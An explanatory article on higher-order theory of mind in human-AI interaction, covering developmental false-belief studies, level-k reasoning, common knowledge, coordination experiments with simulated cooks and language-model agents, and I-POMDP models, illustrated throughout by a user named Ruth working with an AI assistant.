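# Higher-order theory of mind in human-AI interaction: how people reason about what an AI believes they believe

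## What it means to reason about what an AI believes you believe

Higher-order theory of mind is reasoning about what one mind believes about the beliefs of another. People often do this with each other, and they can do it with software too. Suppose Ruth is writing a report with an AI assistant that edits the text and stores it in a shared folder. The assistant tells her that the file is saved, but five minutes later the save fails because the folder is full. The storage service notifies the assistant and also sends Ruth an email, which the assistant can't read. Ruth expects the assistant to stop work and explain the failure to her, because as far as it can tell, she still believes the file is saved. She wants to go home, so she writes first to say that she has seen the error and that the assistant should clear some space and try again.

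The assistant already had the facts about the file. What Ruth's message corrects is the assistant's picture of Ruth.

### Counting the minds

Theory of mind in general means attributing beliefs, goals and other mental states to someone or something in order to predict what it will do. Van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025), in *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI*, describe it as making sense of behaviour one can observe by reasoning about states one cannot. The order of an attribution is the number of minds nested in it, leaving out the person who does the reasoning. Ruth could have any of these thoughts:

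- Zero order: "The file is not saved."
- First order: "The assistant thinks the file is not saved."
- Second order: "The assistant thinks I think the file is saved."
- Third order: "The assistant thinks I think it thinks the file is saved."

"Higher-order" covers the second order and above. The orders lead to different predictions. Ruth can use the first-order thought to predict that the assistant will probably try to save again. She needs the second-order thought to foresee that it will interrupt her with the news. She might use the third-order thought to predict how it will word the news, since it believes she is still relying on its earlier message, which it now has to take back.

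The number of times "thinks" appears in a sentence is only an upper limit on the levels of reasoning the sentence requires. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits a nested question into layers, finds the latest event that settles each layer, and counts the distinct events to get the question's "effective order". In Ruth's case, the error notice settles what the assistant thinks about the file. The four o'clock message settles both what the assistant thinks Ruth thinks and what it thinks Ruth thinks it thinks. The third-order sentence therefore has an effective order of two, and someone who stopped a layer early would still get the right answer.

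### Two stories for children

The distinction between the orders comes largely from developmental psychology. In 1983 Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the first-order false-belief task. A character puts an object in one place and leaves, and the object is then moved. The child has to say where the character will look on returning. The right answer is the old place, where the character still believes the object is, rather than the new place, where it actually is. According to the study's abstract, which appears in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, none of the 3- to 4-year-olds pointed to the right place in both of two such stories, compared with 57% of the 4- to 6-year-olds and 86% of the 6- to 9-year-olds. Forgetting explains little of this, because when the 4- to 6-year-olds answered wrongly, they had forgotten the original location in only about a fifth of cases.

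In 1985, Perner and Wimmer tested how people reason about one person's beliefs about another's beliefs, using a story that Grueneisen, Wyman and Tomasello (2015) retell in *I Know You Don't Know I Know*. John and Mary want to buy ice cream in the park, and Mary goes home for money. The ice-cream man tells John that he is moving to a spot outside the park. He then meets Mary and tells her too, but John doesn't find out. The test question is where John thinks Mary thinks the ice-cream man is, and the correct answer is the park. John is like Ruth's assistant here, and Mary is like Ruth, because she has learned the news through a channel that he cannot see.

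Children usually pass the first-order task at about four. Published ages for the second-order task vary. Grueneisen and colleagues put it at around six, and not before. *Desires and beliefs* (Bianco, Cornaggia and colleagues, 2025) reports seven for the original ice-cream story and five for a simplified version, with about 65% of children succeeding by seven and nearly all by eleven. The form of the test also matters. *Children's first and second-order false-belief reasoning* (2014) reports that 7-year-olds who pass a verbal second-order task fail an equally complex one that uses few words.

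One suggested reason for the extra years is that children must first grasp that a belief can be about another belief. Another is that they grasp this but cannot yet manage the mental load. Arslan, Hohenberger and Verbrugge (2017), in *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind*, tested 89 Turkish children and found that the main predictor of success was the kind of working memory a child needs to process a series of sentences while remembering words. They propose that children have to process nested beliefs one at a time.

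Wrong answers can also show how far a child's reasoning got, provided that different errors lead to different answers. In the ice-cream story, "outside the park" could come from a child who ignores minds or from one who reports what Mary thinks. *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* (Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge, 2017) used a story without this ambiguity. Murat puts his chocolate in a drawer. His sister Ayla moves it to the toy box, and Murat sees her through the window without her noticing. With both children out of the room, their mother moves it to the TV stand. The children in the study were asked where Ayla thinks Murat will look. "TV stand" is a zero-order answer, which gives the chocolate's actual location. "Toy box" is a first-order answer, which gives the place where Murat thinks it is. "Drawer" is correct, because Ayla doesn't know that Murat saw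 her. Of the answers from 72 children aged five and six, only 17% were correct. Among the wrong answers, 65% were first-order and 29% zero-order, so most of the children who failed had considered Murat's belief but not Ayla's belief about it.

Being able to answer such a question is also different from using the answer. In a study by Grueneisen and colleagues, pairs of 6-year-olds earned sweets if they both dropped a ball into the same one of four boxes, without talking. A picture marked one box as the richest. The experimenter then told one child that the picture was wrong, while the partner secretly watched on a monitor. The partner now knew where the sweets were, and knew that the first child was unaware the partner had found out. The partner's best choice was the wrongly marked box, because the first child would expect them to choose it. Of the children who had watched, 46% took that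 box, against 19% in a group who could collect the sweets alone. So some 6-year-olds can act on a second-order belief.

The same choice can also come from different orders of reasoning. In an older game that Grueneisen and colleagues describe, a child empties whichever of two cups an opponent seems likely to pick. A child making a simple guess may empty cup A. A child who expects the opponent to anticipate that will switch to cup B, and one who expects the opponent to anticipate the switch will go back to cup A, so an observer who sees only which cup was emptied cannot tell this last child from the first.

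### A person's reasoning, an AI's model, and answers about a story

When Ruth tries to work out what the assistant thinks she believes, she is doing the reasoning and the AI is its subject. Her thought is second-order even if the assistant is very crude and she is quite wrong about it.

An AI can be designed as a second-order agent, which models what a person thinks it knows. *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) describes a program that learns a card-sorting rule from a human teacher and keeps an estimate of what the teacher thinks it knows. The program uses an I-POMDP, a planning model whose hidden state includes a model of the other agent. When the teacher's behaviour suggests that this estimate differs from what the program has learned, the program comments on the difference by saying "It seems like you want me to know the Class is Shape" and then giving an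 alternative that it has not yet ruled out.

A language model that answers the question about John and Mary is outside the story, and none of the beliefs in question are about it. Van der Meulen and colleagues stress that this is far from taking part in a social situation, and they cite work in which language models did much worse when they had to take individual characters' perspectives through dialogue. A model could in principle answer every question about John and Mary without tracking what its own user believes about it, whereas the card-sorting program tracks its teacher but cannot read a story.

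To find out whether people reason about an AI's view of them, researchers have to study people. To find out whether an AI gains from modelling a person's view of it, they have to compare an AI that has such a model with one that lacks it. They can't establish either from a high score on story questions.

### Does the assistant really think anything?

Ruth's prediction can succeed even if the assistant has no beliefs in any rich sense. It may simply contain a rule to report every error that the user has not acknowledged. *EnactToM* (2026), a test of theory of mind in simulated robots, summarises the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" as predicting a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs and rational agency to it. Accurate predictions justify taking this stance, but they do not show what is going on inside the system.

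Van der Meulen and colleagues similarly separate behaviour from the mechanism that produces it. Someone who opens a door for a colleague may have worked out what the colleague wants or may do it out of habit, and an observer can't tell which. Their examples include Maia, a chess program that learned from human games. In positions with several sensible moves, it predicts the human player's choice about half the time without any explicit model of what the player is thinking.

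The stance can also mislead. A human assistant who overheard Ruth complaining on the phone about the full folder would know that she knew it was full. Ruth may half expect the same of a program that has no microphone. Van der Meulen and colleagues warn that human-like speech and looks encourage this kind of mistake, and they recommend that people develop a "theory of AI mind", an understanding of how the particular system takes in information and acts on it.

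### What "level 1" refers to

Researchers number levels of reasoning about other minds inconsistently. In level-k reasoning, a model from game theory, a level-0 player ignores the partner and a level-1 player makes the best reply to a partner assumed to be at level 0. Some papers on games start at 1 instead, so their level-1 player is the one who ignores the partner. Psychologists who study what children understand about seeing use a different Level 1 and Level 2. Other scales, including those in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) and *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), rate how socially demanding a task is, regardless of how many beliefs are nested.

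| Label | Where it occurs | What it means | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | Level-k reasoning | The player ignores the partner | Zero |
| Level 1 | Level-k reasoning | The player replies to a partner assumed to be at level 0 | First, loosely |
| Level 1 | Games numbered from 1 | The player ignores the partner | Zero |
| Level-one | van der Meulen and colleagues | A person reflects on the partner's thoughts about the situation | First |
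| ToM-0, ToM-1, ToM-2 (also level-L I-POMDP) | Callaghan and colleagues | The agent has beliefs about the task; about the person's beliefs; about what the person thinks it believes | Zero, first, second |
| Level 1, Level 2 | Perspective-taking, as in *EnactToM* | Knowing that someone sees a thing; knowing how it looks to them | Both first |
| Level 1 | *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* | A task that does not require attributing mental states | Zero |
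| Level 1 | *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* | Recognising an obvious intention, perception or feeling | First |

Level-k reasoning corresponds loosely to orders of theory of mind, because a level-1 player only has to predict the partner's move and can do so without attributing any beliefs to the partner.

### Shared and common knowledge

Joint work often depends on what the parties know together, not only on what each thinks about the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) starts from mutual knowledge, which means that everyone knows a fact, whatever they think the others know. For example, every student in a class may know that the instructor will be late while each thinks that nobody else does.

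E(p) means that everyone in the group knows p. Shared knowledge also includes E(E(p)), which means that everyone knows that everyone knows p. It may include further levels, but only a finite number. Common knowledge is the infinite series E(p), E(E(p)), E(E(E(p))), and so on. If one student says aloud that the instructor will be late, the fact becomes common knowledge at once.

An announcement can change what people do even when it tells none of them anything new. The encyclopedia's example is a barbecue at which some diners have sauce on their faces, but nobody can see their own face. The cook announces that at least one person is messy, then rings a bell repeatedly until the messy diners have wiped their faces. If only Ann and Bob are messy, each can see the other's face, so both already knew that somebody was messy. But Ann could not be sure that Bob knew it, because if her face were clean,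 he would see only clean faces. After the announcement, she can reason that if she were clean, Bob would realise he was the messy one and wipe his face at the first ring. When he does not, she concludes that she is messy too and wipes her face at the second ring. Bob reasons the same way about her and wipes his face at the same time. With k messy diners, it takes k rings.

Common knowledge logically requires infinitely many layers of shared knowledge (I know that you know that I know, and so on), which nobody can work through one by one. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, propose that people instead rely on a few layers of explicit reasoning and a sense that some events are public. In their first study, participants read about events such as a car crash that two neighbours saw in each other's presence,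 then rated how certain they were of statements about who knew what. Their certainty that a neighbour knew of the crash averaged 88%. It fell to 76% for statements with two further layers of knowledge, but only to 73% at six. Participants also sometimes attributed too much shared knowledge. When one neighbour had learned of the event without the other's knowledge, 23% of responses still endorsed knowledge of unlimited depth.

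These authors count only the layers beyond the first knower, which matches the orders above if the first knower is the one reasoning. The encyclopedia's count includes the first knower. In one example, a waiter spills gravy on a guest's gown and openly says it was his fault. The guest then knows that the waiter knows that the guest knows that the waiter knows he is to blame. The encyclopedia calls this fourth-order knowledge, but it is third-order reasoning for the guest, who is the first knower and so isn't counted.

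Ruth's message to the assistant looks like a public event of this sort. Because she can see it in the conversation, she will assume from then on that they both know about it and that each knows the other does. That assumption holds only while the message remains in the text the assistant works from. If a long session pushes the message out of that text, it stays on Ruth's screen, and she has no obvious sign that the assistant has lost it.

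## Why dividing work leads to beliefs about beliefs

When two people divide a task, the best part for each to take depends on what the other will take. Suppose Ruth is writing a report with an AI assistant when she boards a train and loses her internet connection. Two jobs remain: the summary, first on the to-do list, and the references, near the bottom. She and the assistant each have time for only one, and neither will see the other's choice until she arrives. The report can go out tonight only if they choose different jobs.

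Ruth might do the references because she thinks the assistant will probably start at the top of the list. But the assistant may leave the summary, the first item, to her because it expects her to start there. Each has to consider not only what the other will do, but also what the other has guessed about them.

### Two jobs and no messages

Level-k reasoning makes this precise by having each level respond to the one below. A level-0 worker takes the obvious job, the summary. A level-1 worker expects this and does the references. A level-2 worker expects a level-1 partner to do the references and so takes the summary. The choice keeps alternating, with even levels doing the summary and odd levels the references.

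| | Assistant at level 0 | Assistant at level 1 | Assistant at level 2 | Assistant at level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth at level 0 | Both do the summary | Success | Both do the summary | Success |
| Ruth at level 1 | Success | Both do the references | Success | Both do the references |
| Ruth at level 2 | Both do the summary | Success | Both do the summary | Success |
| Ruth at level 3 | Success | Both do the references | Success | Both do the references |

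A pair therefore succeeds only when one level is odd and the other even. If two level-1 workers each think one step further, they both do the summary instead of both doing the references. At level 2, Ruth relies on a second-order thought, roughly "the assistant thinks I will do the summary", which is useful only if the assistant is at an odd level. If she doesn't know its level, she can't tell whether another step of reasoning would help or hurt.

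In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents play this game repeatedly. In each round, both agents chose A or B simultaneously and scored 5 points each if their choices differed, up to a total of 75. The agents' orders worked like the levels above. An agent of order k predicts the choice b of a partner of order k−1, then picks the action a that maximises Q(s, b, a), the value of doing a in situation s while the partner does b.

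When the agents could see only their partner's previous choice, pairs with theory-of-mind orders 0 and 0, 1 and 1, 0 and 2, or 2 and 2 scored nothing. Pairs with orders 0 and 1, or 1 and 2, scored the full 75. The same split appeared in a grid game where two agents had to get past each other. The pairs that had scored 75 needed about 6 steps, while the others averaged between 23 and 30, the limit.

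Mu and colleagues conclude that partners should be exactly one order apart, and they build an agent that estimates its partner's order and adjusts to it. Their agents stop at order 2, so the pairs that are one order apart are the same as the pairs with one odd and one even order. In the two-job game, the odd-even rule is more general because a level-0 worker and a level-3 worker also succeed.

The pattern is weaker with more than two options. In *How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior?*, Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2014) showed pairs of people the same row of four or eight boxes, one of which stood out, and paid them only if they chose different boxes. In theory, level-1 players avoid the box that stands out and pick among the rest at random, so two of them facing four boxes would choose different ones two times in three. Two level-2 players would both choose the box that stands out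 and never be paid.

When participants tried to choose a different box from their partner, they chose the one that stood out 23% of the time with four boxes and 15% with eight, close to the 25% and 12.5% expected by chance. When they had to match their partner instead, they chose it more than three times in four, so they had clearly noticed it. In the level-k account, the share of people who choose this box when trying to differ equals the share at even levels, so adding boxes should not change it. The drop was too large to be explained by errors. Based on this and on results from hide-and-seek games, the paper rejects any level-k model in which level 0 behaves the same way in every game.

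Crawford (2018), in *"Fatal Attraction" and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames*, replies that even a naive player can tell a matching game from an avoiding game, so level 0 may well differ between the two. For matching games, Crawford prefers a different account, team reasoning, in which each player picks the rule that would work best if everyone followed it.

Ruth and the assistant could both follow the same rule. If nothing tells them apart, a rule that names one job makes them collide every time. The best they can do is each toss a coin, which works half the time. More generally, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theory of Scene* that two agents drawing from the same probabilities over K targets choose different ones with probability at most 1 − 1/K. With eight targets this limit is 7/8, but it falls as the targets run out, so the chance of clearing all eight in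 four steps without a collision is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 0.27. To do better, the agents need some difference between them that both can use.

### Two jobs and unequal skills

Skill is one such difference. Suppose the report now needs a written chapter and some code to draw its charts. Ruth's success rate is 0.9 at writing and 0.4 at coding, while the assistant's is 0.8 at writing and 0.7 at coding. The team's score is the sum of the success rates for the jobs done, and a job that both take counts once, at the higher rate. The assistant has three of these rates right but wrongly puts Ruth's writing at 0.4, perhaps because it has seen only her hurried notes.

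| Division | True score | Score as the assistant estimates it |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth writes, the assistant codes | 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6 | 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1 |
| Ruth codes, the assistant writes | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 |
| Both write | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Both code | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The assistant takes the writing, because 1.2 beats 1.1. If Ruth ignores what it believes and goes by their true skills, she writes too, and the team gets 0.9 and no charts. If she works out that the assistant underrates her and expects her to code, she codes, and the team gets 1.2. If she can correct its estimate before they start, they get 1.6. The assistant will switch to coding once its estimate of her writing passes 0.5, so she doesn't have to convince it of her true rate, 0.9.

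Ruth's thought "the assistant thinks I intend to code" is second-order, because it is about the assistant's belief about her intention. From it, she can tell that the coding will go undone unless she does it. Her thought "the assistant thinks I write badly" is first-order, because a skill is not a mental state.

Acting on such a thought is risky. If the assistant rates Ruth correctly, it will code, and if Ruth codes too, they get 0.7, the worst result in the table. Let p be the probability that it underrates her. Coding then gives 1.2p + 0.7(1 − p) on average, and writing gives 0.9p + 1.6(1 − p), so coding is better only when p is above 0.75. Ruth should adapt to the assistant's mistake only if she is fairly sure it is making one. If she can easily message the assistant, she should do that instead.

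### Watching what the partner does

Much of Ruth's trouble comes from having to choose before she has seen anything. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Too many cooks*, developed an algorithm called Bayesian Delegation for partners who can't talk but can watch each other. They tested it on simulated cooks in kitchens inspired by the video game *Overcooked*. Take two cooks, Ana and Ben, with a tomato and a lettuce to chop. Ana runs the algorithm as follows, with numbers made up for illustration:

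1. She lists every way of allocating cooks to jobs. There are four: two that split the jobs, and two that put both cooks on the same one.
2. She gives each allocation a starting probability. An allocation that includes a job nobody can start yet gets zero, and among the rest, those that take less time get more. Suppose each split gets 0.3 and each shared job gets 0.2.
3. She watches a move and asks how likely it would be under each allocation. Ben steps towards the tomato, which has a probability of 0.8 if he is on the tomato and 0.2 if he is on the lettuce. Ana's own moves count in the same way, but she has not moved yet.
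4. She multiplies the two sets of numbers and rescales them to add up to 1. "Ben tomato, Ana lettuce" rises from 0.3 to 0.48. "Both on the tomato" comes to 0.32, and the other two fall to 0.12 and 0.08.
5. She acts on the most likely allocation, so she heads for the lettuce. Then she watches the next move and updates again.

The probability of an allocation is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by the probability of everyone's moves at each time step, given that allocation. For each move, the algorithm plans the job and computes Q, the move's value for finishing it. The move's probability is proportional to exp(βQ), where β measures how reliably Ana expects cooks to choose good moves. If β = 0, she expects Ben to move at random, so she learns nothing by watching him. Researchers call this method inverse planning because it works backwards from moves to purposes.

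Ana also has to avoid bumping into Ben. If they are on different jobs, she uses a level-0 model of Ben, imagining that he goes about his job as if everyone else stood still. She then plans her best route around him, which puts her at level 1. If they share a job, she imagines a single planner directing them both and carries out her part of the plan.

Bayesian Delegation therefore reaches only first-order theory of mind. Ana attributes an intention to Ben, but keeps no separate record of what Ben thinks she intends. She comes close to having one when she updates her estimate of who is doing which job, including her own, because she sets aside her private intention and uses only what everyone in the kitchen can see. Ben will often reach the same view of her from that evidence, but if he reached a different one, she could not represent it.

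In the skills example, this algorithm would get Ruth to 1.2. Once she saw the assistant writing, she would turn to the coding without thinking about what it believes about her. It would not get her to 1.6, because the algorithm doesn't represent a mistaken estimate that she could correct. She would also need to watch the assistant and switch tasks easily, and on the train she can't watch it.

Across nine combinations of kitchen and recipe, two Bayesian Delegation cooks needed 35 steps on average. Cooks who started with the same probabilities but never updated them needed 38. Cooks who did update, but started with every allocation equally likely, needed 50, and cooks who took the quickest job for themselves needed 71. So in these kitchens, a sensible shared starting point helped two cooks more than watching each other did. Watching helped more with three cooks, where updating saved about seven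 steps, and with recipes that the cooks could finish in several orders.

Wang and colleagues also asked 45 people to watch pairs of cooks and judge who was doing what. Bayesian Delegation matched their judgements better than the four alternatives did. Because the participants only watched, this result supports the algorithm as a model of first-order inference but doesn't show how people reason when a partner is also reasoning about them.

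### Leaning towards the partner's intention

Pöppel, Kahl and Kopp (2021), in *Resonating Minds*, tried to get by with less planning. Their simulated cooks use active inference, an approach in which an agent constantly predicts what it will perceive and do, and acts so as to reduce its prediction errors. Each cook has a probability for each of its own possible intentions, such as fetching a plate, and estimates the partner's intentions from the partner's movements. In a step that the authors call belief resonance, it then shifts its own probabilities towards the partner's:

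new probability = own + K × (partner's − own)

K, the cook's susceptibility, ranges from 0 to 1. If Ana gives fetching a plate 0.2, thinks Ben gives it 0.8, and has a K of 0.5, her new figure is 0.5. She then rules out actions the kitchen doesn't allow, such as picking something up while her hands are full.

In the two-job problem, this rule is counterproductive because it pulls both workers towards the same job. Pöppel and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not account for dividing labour into complementary sub-tasks. When both cooks knew which soups to make, resonance added almost nothing. It helped when only one of them knew, because the other could pick up the order from the first cook's behaviour. In four of the five kitchens, the team then recovered most of the performance it had lost. The best settings gave the informed cook a K of 0 or 0.1 and the other a K between 0.2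 and 0.9. Two highly susceptible cooks did badly because each tried to follow the other.

The method is also much faster, taking about 0.02 seconds per step, compared with 56 seconds for a pair of Bayesian Delegation cooks on the same machine. The faster cooks needed 61 steps rather than 37 and finished 89% of the tasks rather than 92%, even with the best K values for each task, picked after all had been tried. A human partner might mind the extra steps less than waiting half a minute before every move.

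### Even splits, conventions and roles

Some ways of dividing work need no model of the partner's mind. If both jobs can be split, Ruth and the assistant can each do half of the writing and half of the coding. The writing then scores 0.85 and the coding 0.55, for a total of 1.4. That is more than the 1.2 Ruth gets by reasoning correctly about the assistant's belief, and neither of them has to estimate anyone's skill. The total for an even split is always halfway between the totals for the two ways of giving each partner a whole job. It is therefore only slightly below the better of those two when the partners have similar skills, but far below it when they are specialists. They also still have to agree on who does which half.

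With a convention, such as Ruth always taking the first item on the list and the assistant taking the next, they can divide the work on the train without thinking about each other at all. If Ruth writes and the assistant codes out of habit, they would get 1.6 even while the assistant underrates her, because neither of them uses that estimate of her. But the opposite habit would keep them at 1.2 even after their beliefs became correct.

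Yuan and colleagues tested how well roles can support such a division of work. They paired copies of the same language model, labeling one "Leader" and the other "Follower" but changing nothing else. The two agents had ten steps to collect eight targets and could not communicate. Some targets counted only if exactly one agent chose them, and others only if both did.

Labels alone did not help the agents divide the targets. With the randomness in the model's output turned off, the agents kept choosing the same target and never completed an episode. When the researchers told each agent to predict its partner's choice and respond to that prediction, the pairs succeeded in 71% of episodes across all settings. They succeeded in 99.6% when each agent instead had to work out from the task whether a target needed one agent or both, and then use its label to find its own share.

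Two copies with the same instructions reason to the same depth, so they never end up with one at an odd level and one at an even level. The agents predicted each other with more than 90% accuracy when they had to meet at the same target, but with only about 30% accuracy when they had to split up the targets. Prediction could also do harm. When five agents shared one resource, each expected the others to take from it and rushed to take its own share first. On average, the resource collapsed about a third of the way through the game.

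Yuan and colleagues point out that partners can use a convention to decide who takes which target once they know they must separate, but not to decide whether they must. When the researchers removed the instruction to work out whether to separate, success in episodes that mixed the two kinds of target fell from 99% to 18%. They also note that agents that reason alike find the same division more easily than agents with different styles. Ruth and the assistant may not reason alike, so a role that seems to her to settle the division may mean something else to the assistant.

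### Common ground

Van der Meulen and her colleagues called for a "theory of AI mind". She and two of those colleagues have also studied how partners might stop modelling each other.

*Common Ground Provides a Mental Shortcut in Agent-Agent Interaction* (van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn) defines common ground as information that two parties both have and both know they both have. This shared knowledge is only a few levels deep. For example, drivers in one country keep to the same side of the road and assume that others will too. They wonder what another driver is thinking only when a car comes towards them on the wrong side.

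This view comes from the psychologist Herbert Clark, who held that collaboration rests on common ground by default and that people model each other's perspectives only when something departs from it. Others object that to realise you have common ground with someone, you must know that they know that you know, and so on up to the fifth order. On that view, people need higher-order reasoning to establish common ground, so common ground can't replace it.

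In one simulation, two agents take turns laying numbered cards on four piles that count up or down, without revealing what they hold. An agent that lays too many cards can block its partner's cards. Each agent watches how eagerly the other plays and adjusts its own eagerness. It stops adjusting once its partner's behaviour no longer changes and its own changes no longer raise the score. Pairs in which both agents stopped adjusting at the right time continued to play 87 to 90 of the 98 cards. Pairs drifted back to selfish play slowly if one agent stopped while the other was still adjusting, and quickly if both stopped too early.

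The simulation models "theory of mind" as little more than an adjustable number for eagerness, so it can't show whether common ground replaces nested beliefs. But it shows a weakness of common ground that nobody has described. An agent sees only that its partner has stopped changing, so it has to guess whether the partner also considers the matter settled. That is a guess about what the partner thinks of their shared situation.

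Deeper reasoning may also help to build common ground. In *Higher-order Theory of Mind in the Tacit Communication Game*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij simulated pairs in which a Sender had to communicate a goal to its partner, using a new form of communication that the two had to create together. Higher-order theory of mind helped the pairs reach a cooperative solution faster. Once a pair has a working code, it can use the code without repeating the reasoning that produced it.

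### Saying who does what

Before boarding the train, Ruth could have told the assistant, "I'll write, you code," and neither would have had to predict the other's choice. But whoever assigns the jobs still needs the right facts. If the assistant assigned them using its mistaken estimate of her writing, both would know what to do, but the team would still get only 1.2.

Agreeing on roles also takes time, and Schröder, Heinrich and Kopp (2025) argue in *Towards fluid human-agent collaboration* that it often takes too much when the work is fast or keeps changing. They watched 15 pairs of people, connected by a voice link, play a cooking game for five minutes in each of four kitchens. The pairs settled into stable patterns of work and then changed them, mostly with very few words. One pair began by making separate meals, but after about a minute they noticed that orders were expiring and agreed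 aloud that one would chop while the other fetched ingredients. Another pair had a short discussion after a failed delivery and swapped stations, then swapped back half a minute later without saying anything.

After the game, participants rated how well they could predict their partner's moves at 1.7 on average, on a scale from −3 to 3, and how well their partner could predict theirs at 1.3. The second rating is about the partner's model of the participant, so participants could at least form a view of that model. Schröder and colleagues caution that ratings given after the game can't show what people were thinking while they played.

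For artificial partners, they propose "satisficing" mentalizing: using the simplest model of the other party that predicts well enough, and moving to a more complex one when the other party does something surprising. Ruth could do the same by assuming that the assistant knows what she is good at, and asking herself what it believes about her only when it starts on a chapter she had expected to write.

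## Models that place one agent's decision problem inside another's

To predict what the assistant will do next, Ruth has to reason through its decision. If that decision depends on what the assistant expects her to do, she also has to reason about how it predicts her decision, including how it thinks she predicts its own, and so on. Game theorists and computer scientists have developed several models of this nesting, which differ mainly in what the inner agent can be uncertain about and how the regress ends.

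### Level-k as a chain of best replies

Level-k reasoning needs only a rule for level 0 and a payoff u(a, b) for doing a while the partner does b. A level-k player then chooses

the action a that maximises Σ_b P_{k−1}(b) × u(a, b)

where P_{k−1}(b) is the probability that a level-(k−1) partner does b. The same formula one level down supplies that probability, and so on until level 0. The partner's whole problem sits inside the player's, but it has shrunk to a single prediction. The player has no doubt about the partner's level and learns nothing from a wrong guess. In a related model, the cognitive hierarchy, each player replies to a mixture of all the lower levels.

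In rock-paper-scissors, if level 0 plays paper, then level 1 plays scissors, level 2 plays rock, and level 3 plays paper again. The moves repeat in a cycle, as in the children's game with two cups.

### A planning problem with another planner in it

Level-k players know everything about the world except what their partner will do. Ruth and the assistant each see only part of the world, as when the storage service emails her but not the assistant. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) describes a single agent with this kind of limited view. The agent can't see the state of the world directly, so it keeps a probability for each possible state, updates these probabilities after every observation, and picks the action with the highest expected reward over time.

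*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) extended this to the I-POMDP, in which the first agent is also uncertain about the other agent. For an agent i facing an agent j, the model is a tuple ⟨IS_i, A, T_i, Ω_i, O_i, R_i⟩.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example, with the assistant as i and Ruth as j |
|---|---|---|
| IS_i | Interactive states, each pairing a world state with a model of j | The file is not saved, and Ruth is fairly sure that it is |
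| A | Joint actions | The assistant waits while Ruth checks the folder |
| T_i | Probability of the next world state, given the current one and the joint action | How often a second attempt saves the file |
| Ω_i | Observations that i can receive | Entries in the folder's log |
| O_i | Probability of each observation, given the new world state and the joint action | How often the log records a visit |
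| R_i | Reward to i for each interactive state and joint action | Minutes of Ruth's time saved or lost |

Agent i can model agent j in two ways. An intentional model contains j's beliefs, its rewards and whatever else i needs to solve j's planning problem, and i predicts j's action by solving that problem. A subintentional model is a rule that produces actions without any beliefs, such as a fixed probability for each action. In either case, i can learn about j's model only from what happens in the world, and can change it only through what j observes.

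Suppose the assistant has received an error notice about Ruth's file, but such notices are sometimes wrong. It considers two models of her. In one she is calm and puts the chance that the file is unsaved at 5%. In the other she is worried and puts it at 90%. Two world states and two models make four interactive states, and the assistant has a starting probability for each. It then sees an entry in the folder's log and updates as follows:

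1. It solves Ruth's problem under each model. Checking the folder would cost her 2 minutes, and leaving an unsaved file would cost her 20 minutes of rework. Calm Ruth expects to lose 0.05 × 20 = 1 minute by not checking, so she doesn't check. Worried Ruth expects to lose 18 minutes, so she does.
2. It asks how likely the log entry is in each case. The log records 90% of Ruth's visits, but backup software also leaves such an entry 20% of the time when she has stayed away.
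3. It multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the entry and rescales the results to add up to 1.
4. It works out what Ruth would have learned. Calm Ruth didn't look, so her belief stays at 5%. Worried Ruth looked, so she now knows whether the file is saved.

| File | Ruth | Before | Chance of the log entry | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not saved | Calm | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.236 |
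| Not saved | Worried | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.270 | 0.637 |
| Saved | Calm | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.036 | 0.085 |
| Saved | Worried | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.018 | 0.042 |

The change can alter what the assistant should do. Suppose an interruption makes Ruth lose 5 minutes of concentration, and saves her 20 minutes only if the file is unsaved and she is calm about it. Before the log entry, speaking up would have saved her an expected 0.5 × 20 = 10 minutes, so the assistant should have spoken. Afterwards, the expected saving is only 4.7 minutes, so it should keep quiet. The assistant's probability that the file is unsaved also rises from 0.80 to 0.87, because Ruth is worried more often when something has gone wrong.

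In symbols, the new probability of world state s′ and model m′ is proportional to the sum, over all earlier states s, models m and actions of Ruth's, of

b(s, m) × Pr(Ruth's action | m) × T(s′ | s, actions) × O(observation | s′, actions) × Pr(m becomes m′)

An ordinary POMDP update has only b, T and O. The second factor corresponds to step 1 above, and the last factor corresponds to step 4. The example omits T because nothing happens to the file.

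This assistant is at level 1, or first-order theory of mind, because the Ruths it imagines have beliefs about the file but not about the assistant. At level 2, each imagined Ruth is a level-1 agent who assigns probabilities to states of the file and to models of the assistant. The assistant needs level 2 to represent "Ruth thinks I think the file is saved". Callaghan and colleagues' card-sorting program is a level-2 agent.

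The chain has to end with someone who models nobody. This can be a level-0 agent, which solves an ordinary POMDP and treats the other agent's actions as noise in the way the world changes, or it can be a subintentional model. The modeller chooses this bottom layer, and every layer above depends on that choice. In the example, a level-0 Ruth never relies on the assistant to warn her. The real Ruth might, and then she would leave the folder alone even if she were fairly worried, so the assistant would overestimate how calm she is.

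### One prediction and one confidence per order

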